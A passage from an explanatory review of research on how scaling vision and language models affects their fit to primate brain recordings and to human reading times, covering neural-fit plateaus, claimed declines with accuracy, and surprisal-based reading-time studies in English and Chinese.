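Extra compute raised behavioural fit the most. Among the brain areas, gains in fit were larger for later areas of the ventral stream, with the largest for IT, followed by V4, V2 and V1.

Some networks had little to gain in the early visual areas because they fitted the neural data there fairly well before any training. ResNets and EfficientNets with random parameters had substantial neural fit, although their behavioural fit was almost zero. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture and combine neighbouring results. Even when the filters are random, the network's activity probably preserves enough information about the picture's layout for a regression to predict the responses of some neurons. But random filters don't sort pictures into categories, so they help little on the behavioural test.

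Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, started with lower neural fit and needed more data to improve it. CORnet-S fit well after training on very few images. With the full training sets, these differences mostly disappeared. Some of a transformer's early improvement with scale is therefore catching up with what older convolutional designs have from the start.

### Other ways of training

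The plateau might have come from training on category labels, so Gokce and Schrimpf also trained ResNets with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels. The network learns to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same picture and differently to different pictures. Behavioural fit again kept improving with compute while neural fit levelled off. With DINO, another label-free method, a small vision transformer reached the same level in fewer training steps than with labels, but did not exceed it.

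Gokce and Schrimpf also gave already trained ResNets ten more passes of adversarial training, which had made the errors of ResNet-50 more human-like. The ResNets' scores improved but stayed on the curves fitted to the other models.

They also scored 94 pretrained models from other groups, including CLIP and DINOv2. Those with more extensive training had better behavioural fit, but their neural fit stayed on the plateau. These models differ in more than scale, but their results make it less likely that the plateau is specific to ImageNet and EcoSet.

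Across the suite, behavioural fit closely tracked object classification accuracy. Neural fit rose with accuracy at first and then flattened, though other researchers have reported that it declines among the most accurate models.

### Eight sets of recordings

The 2026 follow-up tested the same suite against eight sets of recordings. Three sets, including two from the original study, came from electrodes in monkeys. The other five came from people: two of fMRI, two of electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and one of the brain's magnetic fields (MEG). Neural fit levelled off in all eight. Adding parameters again helped less than adding data and stopped helping sooner.

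Gokce and colleagues then checked the neural curves against 12 finished models that they had not used to fit them. These models, which had up to 846 million parameters and had trained on up to 2.2 billion pictures, followed the same curves. The neural plateau therefore extends well beyond the original range. The researchers did not test behaviour in this follow-up, so it does not show whether the behavioural curve also keeps rising beyond that range.

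They also scored a few models of particular interest:

| Model | Parameters | Monkey electrodes (V1, V4, IT) | Human fMRI (one of two sets) | Average of all eight sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 0.753 | 0.400 | 0.501 |
| CORnet-S | 53 million | 0.787 | 0.412 | 0.510 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 0.794 | 0.451 | 0.523 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 60 million | 0.804 | 0.444 | 0.539 |
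| ConvNeXt-XXL, trained like CLIP | 846 million | 0.772 | 0.480 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 0.795 | 0.497 | 0.542 |

The average scores of AlexNet, from 2012, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, differ by only 0.041. The gap is wider on human fMRI. Adversarial training raised ResNet-152's average by 0.016 without adding parameters, which is nearly the difference between the ordinary ResNet-152 and Qwen3-VL. These scores cannot be compared with the limit of 0.48 in the original study because the follow-up used different recordings, a different regression and its own noise ceilings.

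*OmniMouse* (2026) reports a related result for networks trained directly on brain recordings, taken from more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The networks' predictions of neural activity improved steadily with more recordings, but the gains from larger networks levelled off. The study is not a replication, because its networks learned to predict neural activity rather than recognise objects, but here too the amount of data limited performance more than network size did.

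### Why behaviour and brain might come apart

The behavioural test is similar to the task the networks learn. Primates recognise objects well, so a network that makes fewer arbitrary mistakes will tend to have confusions more like theirs. Much of the rise in the behavioural curve may therefore come from greater accuracy. The curve could flatten once networks outperform primates on these pictures, as error consistency did on the distorted photographs where models beat people.

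Neurons respond to more than an object's category. The pictures shown to the monkeys varied in the object's position, size and angle and in the background, and the recordings may reflect all of these. A network can improve at naming objects without representing these other properties as the brain does, which fits Braun and colleagues' proof for simple networks.

Some of the shortfall may also come from the regression that links a network to the brain. The original study fitted its regressions for V1 and V2 on fewer than 300 pictures. In the follow-up, Gokce and colleagues varied the number of pictures, and neural fit rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number was multiplied by a given factor. Adding pictures raised the scores more than any other change they tried, including training the networks further on brain recordings. With unlimited pictures, the fitted curves reach a perfect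 score for four of the human datasets, about 0.9 for the newest monkey recordings, and about 0.8 for the larger fMRI set. These limits are extrapolations too, but they suggest that a low score is partly due to the amount of brain data rather than the network.

The follow-up used about 22,000 pictures to fit the newest monkey recordings, and larger networks still stopped improving. A shortage of pictures for the regression therefore would not by itself explain the plateau.

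A linear regression could also miss information that a network represents nonlinearly. Gokce and colleagues tried a more flexible mapping that learns which parts of a picture to use and shares what it learns across individuals. It raised the score on the newest monkey recordings from 0.801 to 0.846, but lowered it on MEG from 0.453 to 0.414. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.516 to 0.527. Similarity analysis showed the same trends with scale, but less clearly. The researchers kept the layers that the regression had selected, so this was not a fully independent check.

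The choice of layer can hide an effect of size. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) studied decoding, which means identifying what someone saw from a brain recording. Larger vision models were not reliably better at decoding from the final layer, but performance improved consistently with size at the best intermediate layer. Gokce and Schrimpf searched for the best layer for each brain area, so the use of final layers cannot explain their plateau. The two results may differ because picking out the right picture is a different test from predicting the activity of every neuron.

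A rise in similarity can also be misleading. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared video and language models with human fMRI by checking whether the same moments were close neighbours in the model and in the brain. The raw similarity score changed with model size, but so did the score for a control with the wrong timing. The larger models' main gain was smoother activity over time, a property that brain recordings share.

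Linear prediction may also be too easy a test to tell good models apart. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of image and video models with human visual cortex and found that very different models got similar scores. In almost every region, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. Such models can still fall short of the noise ceiling, but a linear test that scores them as high as a second human brain may not detect further improvements in how they represent pictures.

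## Whether more accurate vision models are becoming worse models of visual cortex

Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural fit levels off as vision models grow. A group at Brown University that includes Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre makes the stronger claim that neural fit has begun to fall as models have become more accurate. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) first reported the decline. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) added newer models and a proposed cause. Both papers concern the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys.

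Around 2014, however, researchers had found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting IT responses. This suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers.

### The rise and fall on Brain-Score

Brain-Score is an online benchmark where anyone can submit a vision model to be tested against private brain recordings. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues plotted the Brain-Score results of 104 models on three sets of IT recordings against the models' ImageNet accuracy. On all three sets, neural fit got worse as accuracy improved. The 2025 paper reports that neural fit rose until models reached about 70% accuracy, where the best of them explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and then fell.

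One possible explanation is that the pictures used in these recordings are grey and look little like the photographs in ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a ResNet's activity to tell the pictures in the main Brain-Score set from ImageNet photographs, and it was right 98.7% of the time. A network that specialises in colour photographs might predict the brain badly only because the test pictures differ from the ones it was trained on.

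### Two monkeys and 28 photographs

To rule this out, Linsley and colleagues used recordings that another laboratory had made with colour photographs. The same kind of classifier could barely distinguish these photographs from ImageNet images, with an accuracy of 56.5% compared with 50% for guessing.

Two monkeys each saw a different set of 14 photographs. A monkey looked at a fixed dot while a photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds. The experimenters repeated this with the photograph in slightly different positions, so that each time a different part of it fell within the small area of the view to which the neurons respond. They used a grid of 16 by 16 positions for the first monkey and 7 by 7 for the second. This showed which parts of each photograph excited each neuron. They recorded from 63 neurons at two sites in the first monkey and 32 neurons at one site in the second.

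Linsley and colleagues compared 135 models with these maps. They divided each model's activity into patches that matched the grid positions, fitted a regression on all but one photograph, and predicted the neurons' responses to the one left out. They scored each model by its best layer.

The trade-off between accuracy and neural fit appeared at all three sites. For example, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. Neither training without labels nor adversarial training made a difference.

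The 2025 paper extends the comparison to several hundred models and uses a fairer measure of accuracy. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object but have only one official label, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The newer measure accepts several labels, and five people spent a year labelling most of the test photographs, which gives a human score for comparison. The paper found that 111 models scored within the human range and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The trend turned downward at TResNet, a version of ResNet designed to run fast on graphics processors.

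EVA-02 is more accurate than MobileNetV3, which was released four years earlier, but it fits neural data no better. A plateau in neural fit could also explain this. The evidence for a decline is the trend across all the models.

The recordings also have limits. The experimenters chose sites that respond to faces, but ImageNet has no category for faces or people. Linsley and colleagues accept that this could bias the results in ways that are hard to predict, but they note that the neurons also responded to other objects and that the Brain-Score recordings, from object-selective neurons, show the same trade-off. The small number of photographs is harder to address. The grid's thousands of measurements come from only 14 photographs per monkey, so a model that does unusually well or badly on two or three of them could rise or fall far in the ranking.

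### Which parts of a picture people and models use

Linsley and colleagues think neural fit has fallen because the most accurate models recognise objects from different parts of a picture than people do. Their main evidence comes from an online game called ClickMe, in which players teach a neural network to recognise objects. They do this by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identify the object. The game produced maps of the important regions in about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. Different players marked similar regions, and these regions helped people recognise the object more than regions that merely catch the eye.

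To make a comparable map for a model, Linsley and colleagues calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's decision, and counted pixels with a large effect as important. They smoothed the result and correlated it with the human map of the same photograph.

Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate models. In the paper's examples, a vision transformer relied on watermarks and backgrounds, while people had marked the object. The monkey recordings gave similar results. The neurons responded most to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, but the best-matching units in the 84.9% ResNet responded strongly to the background.

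Both maps are indirect measures of what an observer uses. Players mark what they believe will help a student, which may differ from what their own visual system relies on. The model's map shows the effect of very small changes to single pixels, but a model that is insensitive to such changes in a region could still fail if the whole region were removed. Adversarial training is designed to make models less sensitive to small changes, so part of the adversarially trained ResNet's high agreement could come from cleaner maps rather than a more human way of recognising objects.

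Using the same image regions as people does not seem to be enough to produce good neural fit. Adversarially trained models use more human-like regions, but they had no advantage in predicting IT in the 2023 comparison. An intervention provides better evidence for a link. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match the ClickMe maps, using a method called the neural harmonizer, and these networks predicted IT better than any of the 135 ordinary models. So making a model use human-like regions can improve its neural fit, but it is still uncertain whether ordinary models lost neural fit because they stopped using those regions.

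### How one study finds a plateau and another a decline

Gokce and Schrimpf plotted neural fit against training compute, whereas Linsley and colleagues plotted it against accuracy. Compute and accuracy are related, but developers can also raise accuracy without adding parameters, by using higher-resolution pictures, better training recipes or further training on ImageNet itself. The three versions of ViT-22B, for example, were the same size but differed widely in accuracy on distorted pictures.

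Linsley and colleagues describe the decline as a consequence of scaling models up, but their analysis gives little support for that explanation. They divided the models into those less accurate than TResNet and those more accurate, and estimated how much of the variation in neural fit was associated with each model property. In the less accurate group, fit rose with accuracy and training set size. In the more accurate group, none of the design choices, including parameter count, number of layers, training data and architecture type, explained the differences in fit. This doesn't prove that size has no effect, but if size were causing the decline, parameter count should have explained some of those differences.

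A decline across public models is compatible with a plateau, or even a slight rise, within each family of models. Take four invented models:

| Training recipe | Size | Accuracy | Neural fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | Small | 70% | 0.50 |
| Older | Large | 74% | 0.51 |
| Newer | Small | 80% | 0.45 |
| Newer | Large | 84% | 0.46 |

With either recipe, the larger model fits the neural data slightly better. Across all four models, however, fit falls as accuracy rises, because the newer recipe raised accuracy and lowered fit. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly kept the recipe fixed, so their curves largely exclude this effect. Linsley and colleagues compared finished models from a decade of research, during which recipes, data and architectures changed along with accuracy.

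Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines along the best-fitting models at each level of accuracy, known as the Pareto frontier. Strictly, a model is on this frontier if no other model is better on both accuracy and neural fit. A more accurate model on the frontier therefore can't also have better fit than a less accurate one, so the line can only slope downward. This makes the slope weak evidence of a decline. Better evidence is that the best-fitting models have only about 70% accuracy, and that the paper reports a negative correlation between accuracy and fit beyond that point.

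Even the position of the peak could partly be due to chance, because few models reach the highest accuracies. Suppose neural fit varied randomly from model to model, regardless of accuracy. The best-fitting of 100 models would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the best-fitting of four, the number of models that beat people on ImageNet, would be only about 1.0 above. A line through the best-fitting models would then fall at the highest accuracies, even though the typical fit stayed the same.

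The finished models that Gokce and Schrimpf scored stayed on the plateau, so using finished models does not by itself cause a decline. Together, the two lines of work give strong evidence that higher accuracy no longer improves neural fit in IT, and weaker evidence that fit is falling.

### Larger DINOv3 models and human brains

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) reported a more favourable result. DINOv3 is a vision transformer from Meta trained on unlabelled images. Raugel and colleagues trained versions of it from scratch, separately varying the model's size, the length of training and the type of image.

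They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, and with MEG recordings from four people who saw 22,500 pictures. MEG can follow changes in brain activity within a fraction of a second.

To test the effect of size, Raugel and colleagues trained four models for the same number of steps on the same 1.7 billion pictures. The scores below are correlations between predicted and recorded brain activity, averaged over voxels.

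| Model | Parameters | Neural fit | Gain over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 | |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 | 0.005 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 | 0.004 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 | 0.002 |

The scores are low partly because they are averaged over many voxels without correction for noise. In the best voxel, the largest DINOv3 model reached 0.45. Every increase in size improved neural fit by a statistically significant amount, but the gains were small and shrinking. Each step roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, and the last step raised the score less than half as much as the first, so the scores may be approaching a plateau.

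That largest model has 7 billion parameters, but Raugel and colleagues left it out of the size comparison and trained it for twice as many steps. In a separate analysis, its average was 0.09, lower than that of any of the four smaller models. The two analyses may not be directly comparable, so this isn't evidence of a decline, but the benefit of size is reported only up to 1.1 billion parameters.

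The effect of size varied between brain regions, which the averages don't show. Size helped most in regions far from V1, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and made little difference in V1 and V2. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's fit from 0.03 to 0.09, and the fit reached half that final score after about 2% of training, or some 800 million pictures. Fit to early visual areas developed first, and fit to the prefrontal cortex took much longer. Regions farther from V1 generally took longer to reach half their final fit, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time. A study limited to early visual areas could therefore find a plateau while fit elsewhere was still improving.

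Raugel and colleagues also checked whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of regions in the brain. After training, early layers best predicted regions near V1 and later layers best predicted more distant ones, with a correlation of about 0.4. But distance from V1 is a crude way to rank regions. When they used an established map of how far each region is from sensory input in the brain's processing, the correlation rose from −0.32 at the start of training to only 0.13.

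Raugel and colleagues tested the effect of picture type by training three copies of the Large model on 10 million pictures each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the model trained on everyday photographs fitted the brain recordings best in every region they studied. This could be because people grow up seeing such scenes. It could also be because people were shown everyday photographs while their brains were recorded, which would favour a model trained on similar pictures. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

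This study does not directly contradict Linsley and colleagues. It measures the effect of size within one family of models and does not plot neural fit against accuracy. Its recordings also differ, because each voxel combines the activity of very many neurons. A model could match single neurons in IT less well and still predict the combined signal slightly better.

The difference between species is a less likely explanation, because the follow-up to Gokce and Schrimpf's study found a plateau in both monkeys and people. *Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, also reports that language models accurately predict visual responses in both species.

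Another large comparison suggests that many differences between models matter little for neural fit. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) chose 224 models so that they could vary one property at a time, and ran more than 1.8 billion regressions to compare them with human brain recordings. A preprint of the study, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reports that convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well when other factors were the same. Models trained on pictures alone also did almost as well as models trained to match pictures with text. According to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the variety of training pictures made the most consistent difference.

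### What a neural-fit score can hide

If very different models get nearly the same score, they may all resemble the brain in the same way, or the score may not capture how they differ. Several recent studies favour the second explanation.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test based on the relations between brain regions. When researchers use activity in one person's V1 to predict activity across another person's visual cortex, the predictions tend to be good for V1, somewhat worse for V2 and worse still for regions that respond to faces. These scores are V1's alignment pattern. A model layer that represents pictures as V1 does should have a similar pattern. If the layer predicts the face regions as well as it predicts V1, it must contain information that V1 lacks, even if it predicts V1 well.

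The study tested 47 models on fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For each brain region, it correlated the alignment pattern of a model's layer with the pattern found between people. The human patterns were very similar across people, but even the highest-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with nearly equal scores for a region also differed sharply on this test. The study mostly used similarity analysis instead of regression, because regression scores had already reached the level of agreement between people. It concludes that a high score may be enough for a model used to predict brain activity, but that a claim about similar computation needs stronger evidence.

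*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what a model predicts within a single region. Each picture a person sees produces a pattern of responses across the region's voxels, and these patterns vary along a number of dimensions from picture to picture. A model might predict some of these dimensions well and miss others completely, but its average score would not show which.

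Nakamura and colleagues used fMRI from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repetitions of each photograph into two halves and predicted one half from the other. Any dimension that can be predicted in this way is a stable part of the person's response, and its weight shows how consistently it reappears across different splits. They then predicted the same responses from a model, or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each dimension the prediction covered, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The overall coverage of the first *k* dimensions is a weighted average:

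coverage = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *w* is the weight of a dimension and *c* is its coverage. If three dimensions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a model covers them at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, its overall coverage is 0.86, although it misses most of the third.

The first three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the weight on average. As a human standard for comparison, predictions from another person's brain had a coverage of 0.959 for the first dimension and 0.868 for the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues then tested four standard networks, both trained and with random parameters. In some cases the trained and random versions of a network predicted the brain about equally well but covered different dimensions. Their test included only early and intermediate visual areas, where random networks are known to do fairly well, so the problem may be smaller in later areas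 such as IT.

Similarity analysis may also depend on a small part of what a network represents. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions in networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and looked for those that recur in many networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human fMRI recordings. Perhaps any good system for processing natural images will learn these dimensions. But if they determine most of the score, a larger model could gain thousands of new features, human-like or not, and its measured similarity to the brain would hardly change.

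## Larger language models and human reading times

Among larger language models, those that predict text better are often worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. This decline in similarity to humans appears in a simple behavioural measure, whereas the evidence for a decline in vision models comes mostly from brain recordings.

Researchers make this comparison with the help of surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. According to the theory, a word takes longer to read the less predictable it is in its context. Surprisal puts a number on this:

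surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

The logarithm in surprisal comes from treating reading as revising beliefs. Suppose a reader has eight equally likely continuations of a sentence in mind, and the next word fits only two of them. The word had a probability of 2/8, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The probability of each remaining continuation rises fourfold, from 1/8 to 1/2, and the standard measure of how far the reader's beliefs have moved is log₂ 4, which is also 2 bits. Levy showed that surprisal and this measure are equivalent, as de Varda and Marelli (2023) explain in *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*.

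The effect is small but widespread. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* that each additional bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time readers spent on a word. By that estimate, a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 18 to 36 milliseconds longer to read than one with a probability of 1/2. Readers generally spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on.

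Researchers cannot directly observe the probability that a reader gives to a word, so they use a language model's probability instead. Reading times therefore test both the theory and the model.

### Recording how people read

A reader's eyes rest on one word for a fraction of a second and then jump to another. An eye-tracker records where they rest and for how long, which gives several measures for each word:

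| Measure | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| First fixation duration | The first time the eyes rest on the word |
| Gaze duration | All the time on the word before the eyes first leave it |
| Go-past duration | All the time from first reaching the word until the eyes move past it, including looks back at earlier text |
| Total reading time | All the time on the word, including later returns |

Psychologists associate the early measures with recognising a word, and total reading time with fitting it into the meaning of the sentence.

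Self-paced reading needs only a computer. The reader presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. People often press the key before they have finished processing a word, so a difficult word also slows the next one. This spillover is weaker in eye-tracking. Many studies account for it by including the properties of the previous one or two words in their analysis.

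### Computing reading-time fit

Long and rare words take more time in any context. To isolate the effect of predictability, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. A baseline regression uses properties such as a word's length, its frequency and its position in the sentence. A fuller regression uses all of these plus the model's surprisal. Each regression gives a probability distribution over possible reading times for each word, so researchers can calculate how probable it made the times they recorded. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and

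reading-time fit = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

If the gain averages 0.02 per word, adding surprisal makes a typical recorded time about 2% more probable. As with neural fit, Wilcox and colleagues calculate the gain on data they did not use to fit the regressions.

### The rise and the reversal

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal in bits. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as it would be if 20 words were equally likely to come next.

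In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell compared n-gram models, which count how often a word follows the previous few words, with LSTMs, neural networks that read a text one word at a time. As perplexity fell, meaning that the models predicted text better, their predictions of human reading times improved linearly. Later studies, some of which included small transformers, also found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. This is what surprisal theory predicts. It says that less probable words are harder to process, so a better estimate of a word's probability should give a better estimate of its difficulty.

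Among larger transformers, however, the relation runs the other way. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families:

| Family | Number of models | Parameters | Training tokens (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.6 billion | 15 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | 125 million to 20 billion | 247 billion |
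| OPT | 8 | 125 million to 66 billion | 180 billion |

Oh and Schuler used two sets of English reading data. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories. The Dundee Corpus contains the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials, and Oh and Schuler took go-past durations from these recordings. The main comparison used about 385,000 reading times from Natural Stories and 98,000 from Dundee.

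In every model family and on both corpora, each larger model fitted reading times worse than the next smaller one. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and corpus. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories, where there were only four models (p = 0.07). The larger models fitted worse mainly on nouns and adjectives, which they predicted more easily than readers apparently did.

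One possible explanation is that the larger models had seen the test texts during training and memorised them. *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* (Wilcox, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training small models with none, half or all of the test texts in their training data. The average gain per word was 0.0183, 0.0172 and 0.0176 respectively, with no significant difference. Small models may memorise less than large ones, so this result does not rule out memorisation in the larger models. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It found that relatively little of five reading corpora appeared in two large training sets, and that the decline persisted in models trained on text with the overlap removed.

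### The best fit at about two billion tokens

The models in the earlier studies were smaller than those in the later ones and had been trained on far less text. To separate the effects of model size and amount of training text, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, used eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Their developers had saved copies at many points during training, so Oh and Schuler could measure how well each model's surprisal predicted reading times at those points.

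For most of the models, fit to human reading times rose until about 1,000 training steps and then fell. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the peak came after roughly two billion tokens, less than 1% of the full training. At that point, a model's size had no systematic relation to its fit. By the end of training, each model fit worse than every smaller one.

Oh and Schuler then trained eight smaller models, the largest the same size as the smallest Pythia, on about 21 billion tokens. The two largest again fit reading times best at around two billion tokens. Some of the smallest reached their best fit at about four billion and then stayed level. At the end of training, the best fit came from a two-layer model that represented each token with 192 numbers. Smaller models fit worse, as in the studies from 2018 to 2021, but so did larger ones.

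These results make sense if a model's fit to reading times depends mainly on its perplexity and is best at an intermediate value. When Oh and Schuler plotted fit against perplexity, models of all sizes lay along one continuous curve. More training text lowers a model's perplexity, but the number of parameters limits how low it can go. A very small model stops improving before it reaches the perplexity that gives the best fit, or shortly after. A large one passes that point early and keeps getting better at predicting text, while its surprisal becomes a worse match for what readers find difficult. So a comparison of sizes can favour large models, small ones or neither, depending on how much text they were trained on.

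Two billion tokens is more language than a person would hear in a lifetime. Wilcox and colleagues cite an upper estimate of 11 million words a year for what a child hears, and at that rate two billion words would take about 180 years. A network may need more text than a person does to form similar expectations. The position of the peak is also approximate, because Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of their baseline and acknowledge that including it might move the peak. Including frequency probably would not remove the decline with size, because an earlier analysis of GPT-2 included it and found the same ordering.

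Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared ten Pythia models, the smallest with 14 million parameters, with reading times from another English corpus, which records the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. The correlation between surprisal and average reading time, a simpler measure of fit, also rose and then fell during training, so the reversal does not depend on one way of calculating fit.

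### Languages and texts

The eleven-language study by Wilcox and colleagues supports surprisal theory in languages other than English. Adding surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual model, significantly improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time in every language, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. But the study did not compare larger and smaller versions of a model, so it does not show whether the reversal holds in those languages.

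In their other 2023 study, Wilcox and colleagues trained 104 models on text in 13 languages. Models with lower perplexity fit reading times better in every language except Finnish and German. The models were small, and most were trained on between one million and one billion tokens. Even the full English set held only about two billion. Fit is still expected to improve in this range, so the result can be reconciled with Oh and Schuler's.

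De Varda and Marelli tested larger models, four versions of the multilingual XGLM with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters, on ten languages from the same collection of eye movements. Averaged across languages, the smallest version best fit first fixation duration and gaze duration, though it was only slightly ahead of the 1.7-billion version on gaze duration. The 1.7-billion version best fit total reading time. Increasing model size may therefore worsen the fit more for the early stages of reading than for the later ones, when readers go back to work out how a word fits the sentence.

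The largest analysis of English data is by Shain and colleagues, which *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes as covering more than 2.2 million data points from six datasets. The smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, though the two models also differ in their training data.

The clearest exceptions to the reversal come from Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. They tested the models on three corpora of eye movements, from 30 people reading a translated detective novel, 98 reading news reports and 39 reading encyclopedia-style passages. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal in Chinese, but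 Zhu and colleagues found that surprisal improved predictions of reading times on every corpus and measure. The effect of model size varied. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood, averaged over the later part of training.

| Text | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | First fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| Novel | Total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
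| News | First fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| News | Total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia | First fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Encyclopedia | Total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

These numbers are sums over all recorded times, so they can be compared within a row but not between texts. On the novel, larger models fitted better throughout. On the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's gain on total reading time was little more than a quarter of the smallest model's. On the news reports, larger models fitted first fixations worse, as de Varda and Marelli found in other languages, but a middle-sized model fitted total reading time best.

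The effect of training data also varied by text. The largest model's fit to total reading time on the news reports peaked after about 2.5 billion training tokens, close to the English figure, and then fell by 24%. On the encyclopedia passages, the fit peaked after less than 0.2 billion tokens and then fell by 85%. On the novel, it peaked after about 13.5 billion tokens and then fell by 3%.

Zhu and colleagues do not know why the texts differ. The novel is the only narrative among them, so genre might matter, but they cannot separate the effect of genre from those of the corpus's other features. Genre alone is an unlikely explanation, because Oh and Schuler found the reversal on English stories. The novel also supplied far more data, with nearly 47,000 word positions after filtering, compared with fewer than 2,000 from the encyclopedia passages. The steepest decline therefore comes from the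 smallest sample. The reversal has held on several English corpora, but the Chinese results show that it is not universal.

### The sizes that researchers have tested

Comparisons within a model family cover models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. Only Oh and Schuler's first study goes above 12 billion, with GPT-NeoX at 20 billion and OPT at 30 and 66 billion. They left out the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing power. The range is narrower outside English, with models of up to 4.5 billion parameters in the ten-language study and 1.4 billion in the Chinese one.

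The controlled evidence on training data covers only up to about 300 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of what the LLaMA models in the brain study by Antonello and colleagues were trained on. It is not known whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses in much larger models with much more training. These comparisons also use base models, and Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models often fit reading times worse.

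### From tokens to words

Language models predict tokens, which may be only parts of the words people read, so researchers usually add up the surprisals of a word's tokens. If a model gives the first half of a word a probability of 1/8 and the second half, given the first, a probability of 1/2, the word's surprisal is 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

This sum can be wrong at the end of a word. In many models, the space between two words is part of the second word's first token. The probability of the token "car" therefore includes cases where the text continues with "pet", so it is higher than the model's probability for the word "car". In 2024 Oh and Schuler recommended a calculation that accounts for word boundaries. This error is unlikely to produce the whole size effect, since models in the same family generally divide the text into the same tokens.

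Chinese makes the problem harder because it has no spaces between words. For a four-character phrase that means "these talented people", the news corpus marks two words of two characters each, but the models split it into a three-character token and a one-character token. Zhu and colleagues merged such cases into the shortest stretch of text that starts and ends at boundaries shared by both divisions. They could add up total reading times across a merged stretch but could not reconstruct its gaze duration, so they left about 22% of the stretches in the novel and 10% in the encyclopedia passages out of the gaze duration analysis.

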